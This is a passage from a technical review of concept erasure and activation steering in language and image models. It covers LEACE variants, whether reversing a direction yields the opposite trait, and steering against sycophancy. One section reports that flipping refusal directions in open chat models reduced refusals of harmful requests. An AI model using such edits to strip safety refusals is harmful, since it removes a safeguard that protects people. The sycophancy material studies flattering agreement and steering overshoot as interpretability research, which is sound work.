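Two groups with the same average can still differ in ways that a nonlinear predictor can detect. Suppose half of the activations with a concept have a coefficient of 2 and the other half −2, while all those without it have 0. Both groups average zero, so the activations linearly guard the concept, but a predictor that squares the coefficient can identify the concept every time. This is how a small neural network could still recover gender from word embeddings after mean projection.

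Blocking nonlinear predictors reduces accuracy on other tasks much more than LEACE does. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) begin with a LEACE-based projection, then learn a larger one that matches the groups' whole distributions as well as their averages. They tested this on short biographies encoded by BERT. A nonlinear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% achievable by guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. In Belrose and colleagues' test on similar biographies, LEACE lowered profession accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but it did not protect against nonlinear classifiers.

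#### Quadratic erasers that backfire

To also block quadratic predictors, which can use squares and products of an activation's entries, erasure must give the groups the same covariance matrix as well as the same average. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives a least-change method for this called QLEACE. QLEACE applies a different affine map to each class, so it needs the label of every example it edits.

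They used the erasers on images, then trained new classifiers on the results. If erasure works, the classes should be harder to learn. Their measure was description length, which adds up a classifier's validation loss as the training set grows, so a higher number means slower learning. These are the results on a standardised version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
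|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE slowed learning in every network, although the effect in ConvNeXt was hardly larger than the variation between runs. QLEACE had a stronger effect in the simpler networks but made the classes far easier for ConvNeXt to learn, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. Pixel values have a fixed range, and each class's map distorts that range into a distinctive shape. A sufficiently flexible network can learn to recognise these shapes, so the edit itself reintroduces information about the label in another form. In the experiments on Swin and ConvNeXt, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then dropped abruptly below the level for unedited images, so a shorter test would have made the erasure look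 successful.

A version of QLEACE that applies one map to every class avoids injecting the label, but it usually slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Adjusting the images directly by gradient descent didn't backfire either, but it produces no edit that can be reused on new data. All of these experiments trained new image classifiers, so they show what a network can learn from erased data, not how an already trained language model would respond to a quadratic edit.

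### Leakage within task groups

LEACE makes the average activations with and without a concept equal across the whole dataset, but they can still differ within a subgroup. Belrose and colleagues found an early sign of this in a set of biographies, where they compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of men and women in the same job. LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

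He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this problem is unavoidable when the concept and the task are correlated. Their main example is a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In their data, a collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

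Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. If the score keeps its gap of 1 between the diagnoses, images with a tube must score 0.77 lower on average than images without a tube that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to detect the tube. Within each diagnosis, the original average was the same with or without a tube, so erasure across the whole dataset has created an overshoot. A linear score can avoid this only if it has the same average for both diagnoses.

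The same could happen with flattery if it is more common in some tasks than others. If most of the flattering examples are replies to people who shared their writing, LEACE must either remove some of the information about whether the user shared writing or leave a difference between flattering and plain replies within that task.

Experiments on real embeddings were consistent with the proof. He and colleagues applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, and the erased attribute remained detectable within task groups in all four models. On the X-rays, a predictor given only the erased embeddings did worse at finding tubes than one given only the diagnosis. An ordinary audit would therefore have found no leak, even though the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

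An alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the covariance with the concept inside each task group and leaves the part that follows from the task. It deletes at most two dimensions when the task and concept are both binary, and it needs task labels only for fitting. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. Leakage within diagnoses was about the same as with LEACE, partly because neither method prevents nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. Both methods' guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit them. On new data, the remaining difference between the groups grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of fitting examples.

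#### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed SPLINCE to limit the loss of task information. Like LEACE, it sets the covariance between the representation and the concept to zero, but it also keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. This is possible unless the two covariances point along the same line.

In the worked example, suppose the activations' covariance with a task label is (0.5, 0.5). LEACE changes it to (0.25, 0.5). The only linear map that deletes the concept direction and preserves the task covariance sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2, x_2)$, so (3, 2) becomes (2, 2). The expected squared change rises from 1.5 to 2 because the map must also preserve the task covariance.

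SPLINCE doesn't recover any information that LEACE destroys. In this example, LEACE outputs $(x_2/2, x_2)$, projection-out outputs $(0, x_2)$ and SPLINCE outputs $(x_2, x_2)$, so all three depend only on $x_2$. A new linear classifier trained on any of these outputs, without a penalty on large weights, would make the same predictions. He and colleagues also show that SPLINCE must leave the concept detectable within task groups whenever task and concept are correlated, because it preserves the task signal. SPLINCE should have an advantage when the classifier was trained before the edit and stays fixed, as with the later layers of a finished language model, because the position of the edited activations then affects the output.

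## Whether the reverse of a direction means the opposite of the concept

Concept erasure aims to leave predictors unable to tell whether a concept was present. A reflection, a one-sided flip or a strong enough negative steering vector goes further and moves an activation to the negative side of the concept direction. The model will then show the opposite trait, such as harshness in place of flattery, only if three assumptions hold:

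1. Activations at the negative end of the direction represent the opposite of the concept.
2. The model's later layers respond to them accordingly.
3. Pushing an activation towards the negative end changes behaviour in the way that the labels suggest.

Any of these can fail on its own. A direction could have kind text at one end and cruel text at the other even though no later layer uses it. It could also strongly affect kindness, but with the wrong sign.

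### What the negative end represents

Labelled datasets make very different concepts look alike, because the examples for each concept are marked either 1 or 0. The two groups might be plural and singular nouns, kind and cruel remarks, or texts that do and don't mention Paris.

Whether a reversed coefficient has an obvious meaning depends on the concept. An English noun in a sentence is nearly always singular or plural, so reversing a plural coefficient should point to the singular. The midpoint is the unusual case, because few sentences contain a noun that is neither. Kindness also has an opposite, but most text, such as a bus timetable, is neither kind nor cruel. Reversing a kindness coefficient could move an activation past neutral text to cruelty, provided that cruel text lies further along the same line. Mentioning Paris has no opposite. Texts that don't mention it are about everything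 else, so a coefficient of −5 along a Paris direction has no obvious meaning.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem with deleting a concept when they built a benchmark for explanation methods in *LIBERTy*. Its pairs of texts differ in one concept and whatever that concept causes, such as two interviews with a nurse who works in psychiatry in one and in intensive care in the other. An explanation method estimates how much the change affects a model's prediction, and the benchmark compares this estimate with the actual difference between the predictions for the two texts.

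Toker and colleagues used LEACE, one of the methods, only on medical forum posts, where erasing "headache" naturally means that the patient has no headache. They consider erasure ill-defined for gender and occupation, where a change replaces one value with another rather than removing it. Deleting the information about which department a nurse works in doesn't describe a nurse who works in no department. Reversal also has no clear meaning with four departments, since intensive care is not the opposite of psychiatry.

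The LEACE theorem doesn't require a concept to have an absent state. But LEACE moves both group averages to the overall average, so the result may be closer to "unknown whether the patient has a headache" than to "no headache". This may be one reason it did poorly even on the medical posts. In the benchmark's comparisons of the effects of two symptom changes, LEACE put them in the right order 46% of the time. The best method, which looked for a similar post with the other value of the symptom, was right 75% of the time, though that average also includes models on which LEACE could not run.

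#### How a network can represent absence

A network may use separate neurons for the presence and the absence of the same concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes several ways for a neuron to signal an absence. If the neuron's activation function can output negative values, a single neuron can signal presence with positive values and absence with negative ones, or the reverse. If the function outputs zero for every negative input, absence needs its own neuron. That neuron has a negative connection from the concept and a positive input from another source, such as a constant, an average or another concept.

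Suppose an absence neuron for Paris computes

$$n = \max(0,\ 2 - 2x),$$

where $x$ is the strength of the Paris signal. Text about Paris has $x = 1$, which gives $n = 0$. Text about anything else has $x = 0$, which gives $n = 2$. Projecting out the Paris signal sets $x$ to 0 and produces the ordinary absence value of 2. Reversing the signal sets $x$ to −1 and produces 4, twice the value that any normal text produces. The later layers then receive an exaggerated absence of Paris, which they have never met in training, and the neuron's definition does not determine what they will do with it.

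A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have unrelated functions. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A concept direction usually combines thousands of neurons, so its two ends can differ in even more ways.

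#### Denial and missing information

A text can also deny a concept, which differs from omitting it or expressing its opposite. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured how adding "not" to a phrase shifts its embedding in models that match images to text. The shift was about 31% as long as the embedding, and the average cosine similarity between shifts for different concepts was 0.62.

If "not X" were just the reverse of X, the shifts for unrelated concepts should point in unrelated directions, because each would follow its own concept. A cosine of 0.62 suggests that they share a large "not" component. Some of that component may only reflect the extra word. Even so, reversing a concept's own direction would be unlikely to reproduce the shared component.

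#### Comparison examples

The examples used to compute the direction determine which of these cases the negative end resembles. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to control this for abstention, where a model declines to answer because a question is ambiguous, beyond its knowledge or unsafe. Earlier studies of refusal took their two groups of questions from separate datasets, so the direction could also reflect other differences between the datasets. To avoid this, the paper proposes having a language model take a question and replace the phrase that triggers abstention with a blank. Filling the blank with a phrase of the opposite kind gives a matching question that is otherwise the same.

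This method keeps the topic and most of the wording constant, but the choice of filler still determines whether the negative end represents the concept's opposite or just its absence.

#### A reversed stereotype still depends on gender

Even when a concept has a clear opposite, steering a model to that opposite may not solve the developer's problem. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to act as planning experts and choose between two facilities for a community described as either 80% men or 80% women. One facility was stereotypically male, such as a sports field, and the other was stereotypically female, such as a beauty salon.

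One reply recommended a shopping mall for the mostly male community because "men are more likely to engage in shopping activities compared to women". This reverses the usual stereotype, but the recommendation still depends on gender, which is why a developer can't treat a reversed association as neutral. Nobody had edited the model's activations, so the example doesn't show what an activation edit would do.

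Su and colleagues measured how much the choice depends on the residents' gender with an odds ratio, which is 1 when gender makes no difference. If a model starts with a ratio of 1/5 and an edit exactly reverses its preference, the new ratio is 5. The natural logarithm of the ratio goes from about −1.6 to about 1.6, so the dependence has changed sign but is just as strong.

Reflecting a coefficient has the same limitation, so a developer who wants decisions that don't depend on gender needs to remove the information instead. Reversal only makes sense if the developer wants the opposite behaviour.

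### How later layers respond to the negative end

The clearest evidence that a model can treat the two sides of a direction as two meaningful states comes from experiments on grammar. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* applied a method called AlterRep to several sizes of BERT, using sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy" with the verb "is" hidden. The hidden verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as part of the clause, it should instead predict "are", to agree with "officers".

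Whether a word is inside a relative clause is a useful test of reversal because either answer, inside or outside, determines which noun the verb should agree with.

#### AlterRep's flip rule

AlterRep began with eight rounds of INLP, which produced eight orthogonal directions, $u_1$ to $u_8$, each of which helped to separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. AlterRep then kept those directions and created two edited versions of the activation for the hidden verb:

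$$a^{\text{inside}} = a_\perp + 4\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lvert a \cdot u_i \rvert\, u_i, \qquad a^{\text{outside}} = a_\perp - 4\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lvert a \cdot u_i \rvert\, u_i,$$

where $a_\perp$ is the part of the activation at right angles to all eight directions.

The "outside" version applies a one-sided flip along each direction, making any positive coefficient negative, and then multiplies the result by 4. Coefficients of 4, 1 and −2 become −16, −4 and −8. All eight probes then classify the word as outside the clause, with higher confidence than before. The "inside" version turns the same coefficients into 16, 4 and 8. The experimenters chose a strength of 4 and eight dimensions, but other settings gave similar trends.

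The training data included both "My cousin that liked the book hated movies", in which "liked the book" is part of a relative clause, and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", in which it is not. The probes therefore couldn't succeed by recognising particular words. All the training verbs were in the past tense and had the same form in the singular and plural, which made it less likely that the edit would change agreement directly.

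#### Only the middle layers followed the grammar

The experimenters edited one layer at a time and let the rest of the model run as usual. They then measured the wrong verb's share of the total probability BERT gave to "is" and "are". An edit towards "inside" should raise this share when the two nouns differ in number, and an edit towards "outside" should lower it.

Probes could find information about clause boundaries at every layer in all the versions of BERT. But only edits in the middle layers consistently changed the verb as English grammar predicts. In other layers, an edit could reverse every probe's classification without producing the corresponding change in the model's predictions. In the standard-sized BERT, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, so the model seems to represent clause boundaries in a fairly general way.

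These results support the view that reversing a direction produces the opposite of a concept when the concept has two definite states and the edit acts at a layer whose output the model uses. They are weaker evidence for a personality trait, because BERT had seen many words on both sides of clause boundaries, while an assistant may have produced many plain replies but very few that contradict the user for no reason.

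#### Projection and flipping in chat models

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compared deleting and flipping more directly. In five open chat models, they used INLP to find directions that separated activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. One edit projected out these directions, and another flipped the coefficients along them.

Projection left the activations between the harmful and harmless clusters, whereas flipping moved them into the opposite cluster. Flipping reduced refusals about as much as projecting out the difference in means did. Projecting out the INLP directions consistently reduced refusals less.

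That difference is expected if later layers respond to an activation's position along these directions. Flipping made the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, while projection moved them only part of the way. But flipping also moves activations further than projection, so its stronger effect could come partly from the size of the edit.

Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that the models encode the absence of a concept differently from its opposite, and leave the question to future work. But the "opposite" cluster consists of activations on ordinary, harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. These requests lack harmful content, so they mark the neutral level rather than the opposite of harmful. On this reading, flipping moved activations from one cluster to the other, and projection left them partway because zero happened to lie between the harmful and harmless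 clusters.

Dang and Ngo's last-layer measurements, made with a different direction, show that the effect of reflection depends heavily on where zero lies. In Llama 3.2 3B, reflection would change the average cosine on requests that models normally refuse from 0.32 to −0.32, close to the neutral level of −0.28. In Gemma 2 9B, it would change the average from 0.68 to −0.68. That is 1.12 below the neutral level of 0.44, more than four times the original gap between the groups.

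Flipping the direction can therefore act like ordinary removal in one model and overshoot by a large amount in another. It is still unknown whether activations far beyond the harmless cluster would represent some opposite of refusal, because neither edit in the chat-model comparison moved the average there.

### Whether behaviour moves in the expected direction

Braun found that steering has the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs, mostly when the concept direction separates the example groups poorly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that some directions detect a trait very well but suppress it when added and promote it when subtracted, so using only directions that separate the groups well isn't enough to prevent reversed effects.

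#### Inverted steering vectors

Torop and colleagues worked with individual attention heads. For each head, they computed the difference in means between its outputs on texts with and without a trait. They called the result an inverted steering vector if it met three conditions:

- It separated the two groups well, so that a text with the trait usually had a higher coefficient than a text without it.
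- Adding it lowered the average score for the trait, and subtracting it raised the score, by a substantial amount.
- The effect changed fairly steadily with the strength of the edit, over the range in which the model still wrote coherently.

They found such vectors in three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B) and across five concepts. In Olmo, for example, a vector that was good at detecting short-sighted choices reduced short-sightedness when added. The reversal appeared in the average over many questions, so a few unusual inputs can't account for it.

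A thermostat is a rough analogy for how a component can detect something and also cause it to decrease. Its sensor reads high when the room is warm. If someone holds a match under the sensor, the reading rises, the heating switches off and the room gets colder. Similarly, a head could respond to a trait while sending a signal that causes later layers to reduce it. Torop and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

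They did find a pattern in the later heads. Let $s(q)$ be the coefficient of a later head's output along that head's own concept direction for question $q$, and $s_\alpha(q)$ the coefficient after an edit of strength $\alpha$ to the earlier head. The average response is

$$R_\alpha = \frac{\text{mean of } s_\alpha(q) - s(q)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(q)}.$$

If the average coefficient in the later head falls from 2.0 to 1.4 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the response is (1.4 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −1.2. Adding an ordinary steering vector tended to raise the coefficients in later heads that were good at detecting the trait, while adding an inverted one tended to lower them, as though the trait were absent. This happened even though the edited head showed more of the trait.

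An engineer can calculate this response without generating any text and use it to decide whether to flip a vector's sign. Torop and colleagues tested the correction with Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers the attention heads that best detect a trait. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

If a developer subtracted an inverted vector to reduce flattery, the model would produce more flattery. This is easy to fix once the developer knows the vector is inverted. But the finding concerns the outputs of individual heads, so it doesn't show how often a direction for a whole layer is inverted.

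#### Sharp directions

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for reversals in steering vectors that act on a whole layer. They defined a loss $L$ as the negative log-probability of a word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" as the first word of a positive reply. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to begin in the intended way. Near a steering vector $v$, a small extra push of size $\varepsilon$ along a direction $e$ changes the loss approximately as follows:

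$$L(v + \varepsilon e) - L(v) \approx g\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\,\varepsilon^2.$$

Here $g$ is the slope along $e$ and $\lambda$ is the curvature. Azizi and colleagues use "sharp" for the directions with the largest absolute curvature.

The formula shows why reversing a push need not reverse its effect. The slope term changes sign with $\varepsilon$, but the curvature term doesn't. Take $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$:

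| Push $\varepsilon$ | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| −0.1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Where the slope of the loss isn't zero, small enough pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects, as the slope predicts. But at a size of 0.5, both pushes raise the loss, so both make the intended word less likely. A useful edit may need to be much larger than the pushes for which the slope predicts the right sign.

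Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four behaviours: sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. They used three layers per model, which gave 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. In each, they steered with only the part of the difference in means that lay within the 15 sharpest directions. The effect went against the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the combination.

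The lower end of that range is barely above chance. The measure also uses only the first word of the reply, and counts a case as reversed if a word for the opposing behaviour is more likely than the intended one. The printed formula doesn't subtract the unedited model's preference, so a model that already favoured the opposing word could count as reversed even if steering had moved it slightly towards the intended one.

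Results on longer replies also support the finding. Azizi and colleagues removed the sharp part of the steering vector, which accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, and the cleaned vector had a cosine of more than 0.974 with the original. Yet the cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 combinations they tested with open-ended generation.

Changing the sign can fix an inverted steering vector, but not a sharp direction. Azizi and colleagues describe the sharp part as noise because, in a further experiment, it disrupted control of the model whichever sign they used. They attribute this to later layers, which amplify small changes along these directions in ways that vary between inputs. Reversing a sharp direction may therefore seem to produce the opposite trait on one prompt but cause an unrelated disturbance on another.

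They also report that the whole difference-in-means vector, the standard choice of direction, had the wrong sign at most layers for three of the four behaviours. However, they computed each vector from only 20 pairs of examples, and a larger or more varied set might have given a more reliable direction.

Kazei also found that the sign mattered little for a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. Pushes in both directions, at six strengths in all, changed the verdict on 10 of 30 questions at least once. Five questions accounted for most of the changes, and the verdict on one changed at every strength in both directions. The verdicts on these questions may simply have been easy to change, in which case the concept assigned to the direction had little effect on the result.

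#### Mathematical concepts and very strong pushes

A vector can also have the expected effect at moderate strength but lose it at higher strength. Gangloff (2026) studied this in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, using mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "metric space". Each concept's vector was the average activation on texts about that concept minus the average activation on texts about all the concepts. These concepts are more like "mentions Paris" than "kind", because a ring has no opposite.

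Gangloff steered two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using the vector of a broader concept on texts about a narrower one. For example, "ring" is broader than "field" because every field is a ring. Gangloff then ran the generated text through the unedited model and measured the average coefficient along the broader concept's vector. Measuring during generation would have counted the added vector itself, which is absent when the unedited model processes the finished text.

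The results depended heavily on the strength of the edit, measured as a multiple of the typical activation length:

| Strength | Effect of subtracting the broader concept |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1 (32B) or 0.15 (7B) | Little or no change in the readout |
| About 0.15 (32B) or 0.24 (7B) to 0.55 | The readout fell, as expected |
| 1.3 and above | The readout rose by 28 to 209 standard deviations |

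At high strength, the readouts of all the concepts rose together, and at a strength of 1.3 the broader concept ranked only 62nd to 68th of 136. The rise in its readout therefore doesn't mean that the text had become more about that concept. The texts that Gangloff inspected had become stray punctuation. On text so unlike anything used to compute the vectors, a large coefficient no longer indicates that the concept is present. By the same reasoning, a very negative coefficient on such text wouldn't indicate the concept's opposite.

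Adding the vector at these strengths was just as erratic, and changed the readout by anywhere from −12 to +3 standard deviations. At a strength of 2, it left the readout below the unedited level in both models. The formula for slope and curvature applies only near a given point, so it can't predict effects this far from it, but the loss of a consistent sign is the same kind of failure.

Within the range of strengths that worked, subtracting the direction made the concept less prominent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the broader concept's name appeared 0.51 times per 100 words without steering, 0.43 times at a strength of 0.36, and 0.33 times at 0.55. A judge model that compared the texts also scored them as less about the concept at 0.36 (−0.18), but random directions produced −0.11, so most of that apparent effect could have come from disturbing the text. There was no sign of an opposite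 concept, and it is hard to say what the opposite of "ring" would be.

Setting the coefficient to zero suppressed the concept more cleanly than subtraction did. It lowered the readout by 0.58 standard deviations and the text's log-probability under the unedited model by only 0.11 per token. For a concept without an opposite, there is little reason to prefer an edit that pushes the coefficient below its normal range.

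The weak effects may also reflect a difference between directions that detect a concept and directions that make a model write about it. Gangloff computed the direction that most increased the probability of each concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the cosine between this direction and the concept vector never exceeded 0.11 in either model, and the median was 0.02 or less. For emotions, the average cosine was also small, at 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one, but steering towards an emotion made the model write the emotion's name, which steering towards a mathematical concept rarely did. Evidence that an emotion or personality direction can be pushed both ways therefore doesn't show that a topic direction can be.

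Strong pushes can fail for behaviours as well as topics. When Kazei pushed a Gemma model backwards along its refusal direction, the replies began with garbled Russian-looking and French words. Kazei suggests that the direction was partly entangled with the model's ability to process the prompt stably, and that the reversed push moved the activations outside their normal range. A judge that checked only for refusals could have scored those replies as successes.

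## From agreeing too much to disagreeing too much

Sycophancy is agreement that a model gives to please the user. It makes a good test case for overshoot because agreement is often correct, as when a user writes that the Earth is round. After an edit, the model should accept true claims, reject false ones, and change its answer when the user gives a good reason but not when the user merely objects.

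The overall agreement rate can't show whether an edit has hit that target. Suppose users make 50 true claims and 50 false ones.

| | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Overall agreement | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 45 (90%) | 25 (50%) | 70% | 40 points |
| Edit A | 45 (90%) | 5 (10%) | 50% | 80 points |
| Edit B | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 50% | 20 points |

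Both edits lower the overall rate of agreement by the same amount. Edit A removes only mistaken agreement, which doubles the gap between how often the model agrees with true claims and how often it agrees with false ones. Edit B removes mostly correct agreement, so the model's agreement is a weaker sign that a claim is true than it was before the edit.

### A model that would not plainly say yes

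Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, encountered overshoot while studying why language models that talk to each other drift towards the same few ideas. They suspected sycophancy and tested this by applying negative steering at layer 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their steering direction was the difference in means between answers that matched a user's stated opinion and answers that didn't.

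The score is the average difference in log-probability between the matching answer and the other one on 300 held-out questions, so zero means no preference. Without steering, the score was 1.53, which makes the matching answer typically 4.6 times as likely as the other. It fell to 0.63 at a strength of 10 (1.9 times as likely) and 0.24 at a strength of 20 (1.3 times).

At a setting of 20, the model's open-ended replies became brittle and contrarian, so Kong and colleagues chose 10, which still gave usable text. Even at 10, when they wrote "2+2=4" and asked whether the model agreed, its reply began "No, I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree" and then called the statement a mathematical fact. The unsteered model had simply said yes. Another reply was arguably an improvement. When asked to back the user in an argument with a friend without hearing the friend's side, the steered model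 declined to take sides.

Kong and colleagues call this pattern "forced contrarianism". They offer these replies as illustrations and give no failure rate, so the examples show that overshoot can happen but not how often. Their benchmark score never fell below zero, so by that measure the model still leaned towards the user's opinion even at the setting where it struggled to affirm that 2+2=4.

### Testing both sides of a topic

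Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, systematically measured the loss of correct agreement in the same model. On each of 25 topics, the user took one position in one conversation and the opposite position in another. The topics ranged from matters of taste (cats or dogs) to facts (a flat or a round Earth). Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend, share its genuine opinion and answer yes or no before explaining, and ran each version 20 times.

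Testing a model's response to each side of a topic can help distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference, even without steering. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred movies, so it had a stable preference. On seven other topics, including cats and dogs, it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which Buchan classed as sycophantic.

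The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before a disagreement minus the average before an agreement. Buchan added it at strengths from 0.25 to 4. Up to a strength of 2, more than 88% of replies were valid and their length did not steadily decline. At 4, fewer than 68% were valid, so Buchan ran the main comparison at 2.

At that strength, agreement fell by 88.9% on the sycophantic items and by 14.3% on correct statements of the hard facts. Both groups had started at similar levels (93.2% and 95.7%). The vector therefore weakened agreement in general, but it reduced agreement with established facts much less. If it had captured only sycophancy, agreement with the facts would not have fallen, and if it had pushed every answer equally towards "no", both groups should have fallen about equally. The 14.3% figure is uncertain. Buchan's breakdown by category puts the loss at 20%, and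 in a sweep with fewer trials the model affirmed the correct facts only 72% of the time at a strength of 2.

A test that used only false claims would have missed this. The unsteered model already accepted fewer than 6% of the false hard facts, so the edit could have lowered that rate only slightly and would have looked harmless.

The edit can also do damage when there is little sycophancy to remove. Under a neutral prompt, the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic items. Steering at a strength of 1 cut its agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a 3% drop under the friendly prompt. The difference between prompts may be smaller, because in the sweep, agreement under the friendly prompt fell to 78% at the same strength. A developer who leaves the edit on for every conversation would reduce agreement with correct facts in many conversations that didn't need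 the edit.

Overshooting is harder to judge on matters of taste. At a strength of 2, the model agreed with about 9% of the sycophantic items, so it usually said no to both "cats are better" and "dogs are better". That could be reflexive disagreement, but the unsteered model also rejected both sides under the neutral prompt, and someone who thinks neither animal is better could reasonably say no to both. Counting yeses and noes can't separate these cases, so an evaluator has to read the explanations.

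Buchan's result may not generalise. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a meaningful test of side effects.

### Separating mistaken agreement from correct agreement

Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupied largely separate subspaces of Llama's activations, yet the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. The choice of examples may be part of the reason. The vector contrasted agreement of every kind with disagreement, so nothing in the subtraction singled out mistaken agreement.

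Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed separate directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly, and counted agreement as genuine if the user's claim was true and sycophantic if it was false. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). From around layer 20, steering along one direction changed that kind of agreement with little effect on the other. Two smaller models gave similar results. Buchan's edit at layer 8 may have been too early in the network, although steering at layer 24 of that model had almost no effect.

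This evidence has a gap for developers who want to remove sycophancy, because the main experiment didn't subtract it from a sycophantic model. The experimenters had kept only questions the model could answer, so the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims. They therefore added sycophantic agreement and, separately, subtracted genuine agreement.

Adding a direction may change a model's behavior by a different amount than subtracting it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) steered three open models by equal amounts both ways on 20 prompts that contained misguided beliefs. A judge model scored sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised the score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 3B and 20.2 in Tülu 3 8B, while subtracting it lowered the score by only 6.2 and 5.2. In OLMo 3 7B, adding it raised the score by only 0.8, while subtracting it lowered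 the score by 11.0. The unsteered scores were all below 28, which left less room to fall than to rise. The test also couldn't reveal contrariness, because disagreement was the right reply to every prompt.

### Pushback with and without evidence

A model should also change its answer during a conversation when the user gives good evidence against it, such as a quote from a reliable source, but not when the user only asks "are you sure?" An edit that just makes the model less likely to change its answers will help it keep correct ones, but will also keep it from correcting wrong ones.

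Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate them with a two-turn test:

- **Unsupported yielding** applies to questions that the model first answers correctly. The user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that the model then drops.
- **Rational updating** applies to questions that the model first gets wrong. The user supplies a note that supports the correct answer. The updating rate is the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects.

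They measured updating twice, once with the note presented as a reference and once as the user's own claim.

Their main experiments changed the models by training, and the side effects were sometimes larger than the benefit. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure lowered yielding on a fact-checking dataset by 32.9 points, but it also lowered updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. Training for both goals together failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

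For steering, Ma and colleagues computed a yielding direction from the average shift in activations when the user applies pressure, and an updating direction from the average shift when the user supplies evidence. The cosine between them was typically about 0.6, so subtracting the yielding direction also subtracts part of the updating direction. Orthogonalising removes the part of the yielding direction that lies along the updating direction, just as centred ablation removes the part of a concept direction that lies along the average neutral activation.

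Suppose the yielding direction is (1, 0) and the updating direction is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting one unit of the yielding direction lowers the yielding coefficient by 1 and the updating coefficient by 0.6. Orthogonalising the yielding direction against the updating direction and scaling the result to length 1 gives (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting one unit of this new direction lowers the yielding coefficient by 0.8 and doesn't change the updating coefficient.

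Ma and colleagues tested 36 steering settings across four models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't rise and updating improved with both versions of the note. Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10, but the count rose from 0 to 3 in Llama 3.2 3B and fell from 2 to 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The definition is lenient, since the one selective setting in Qwen3-8B left yielding unchanged and improved updating by only 1.3 points. Gemma 3 4B's best result came without orthogonalising. Yielding fell by 10.3 points, and updating rose by 6.2 points with one version of the note and 9.9 with the other.

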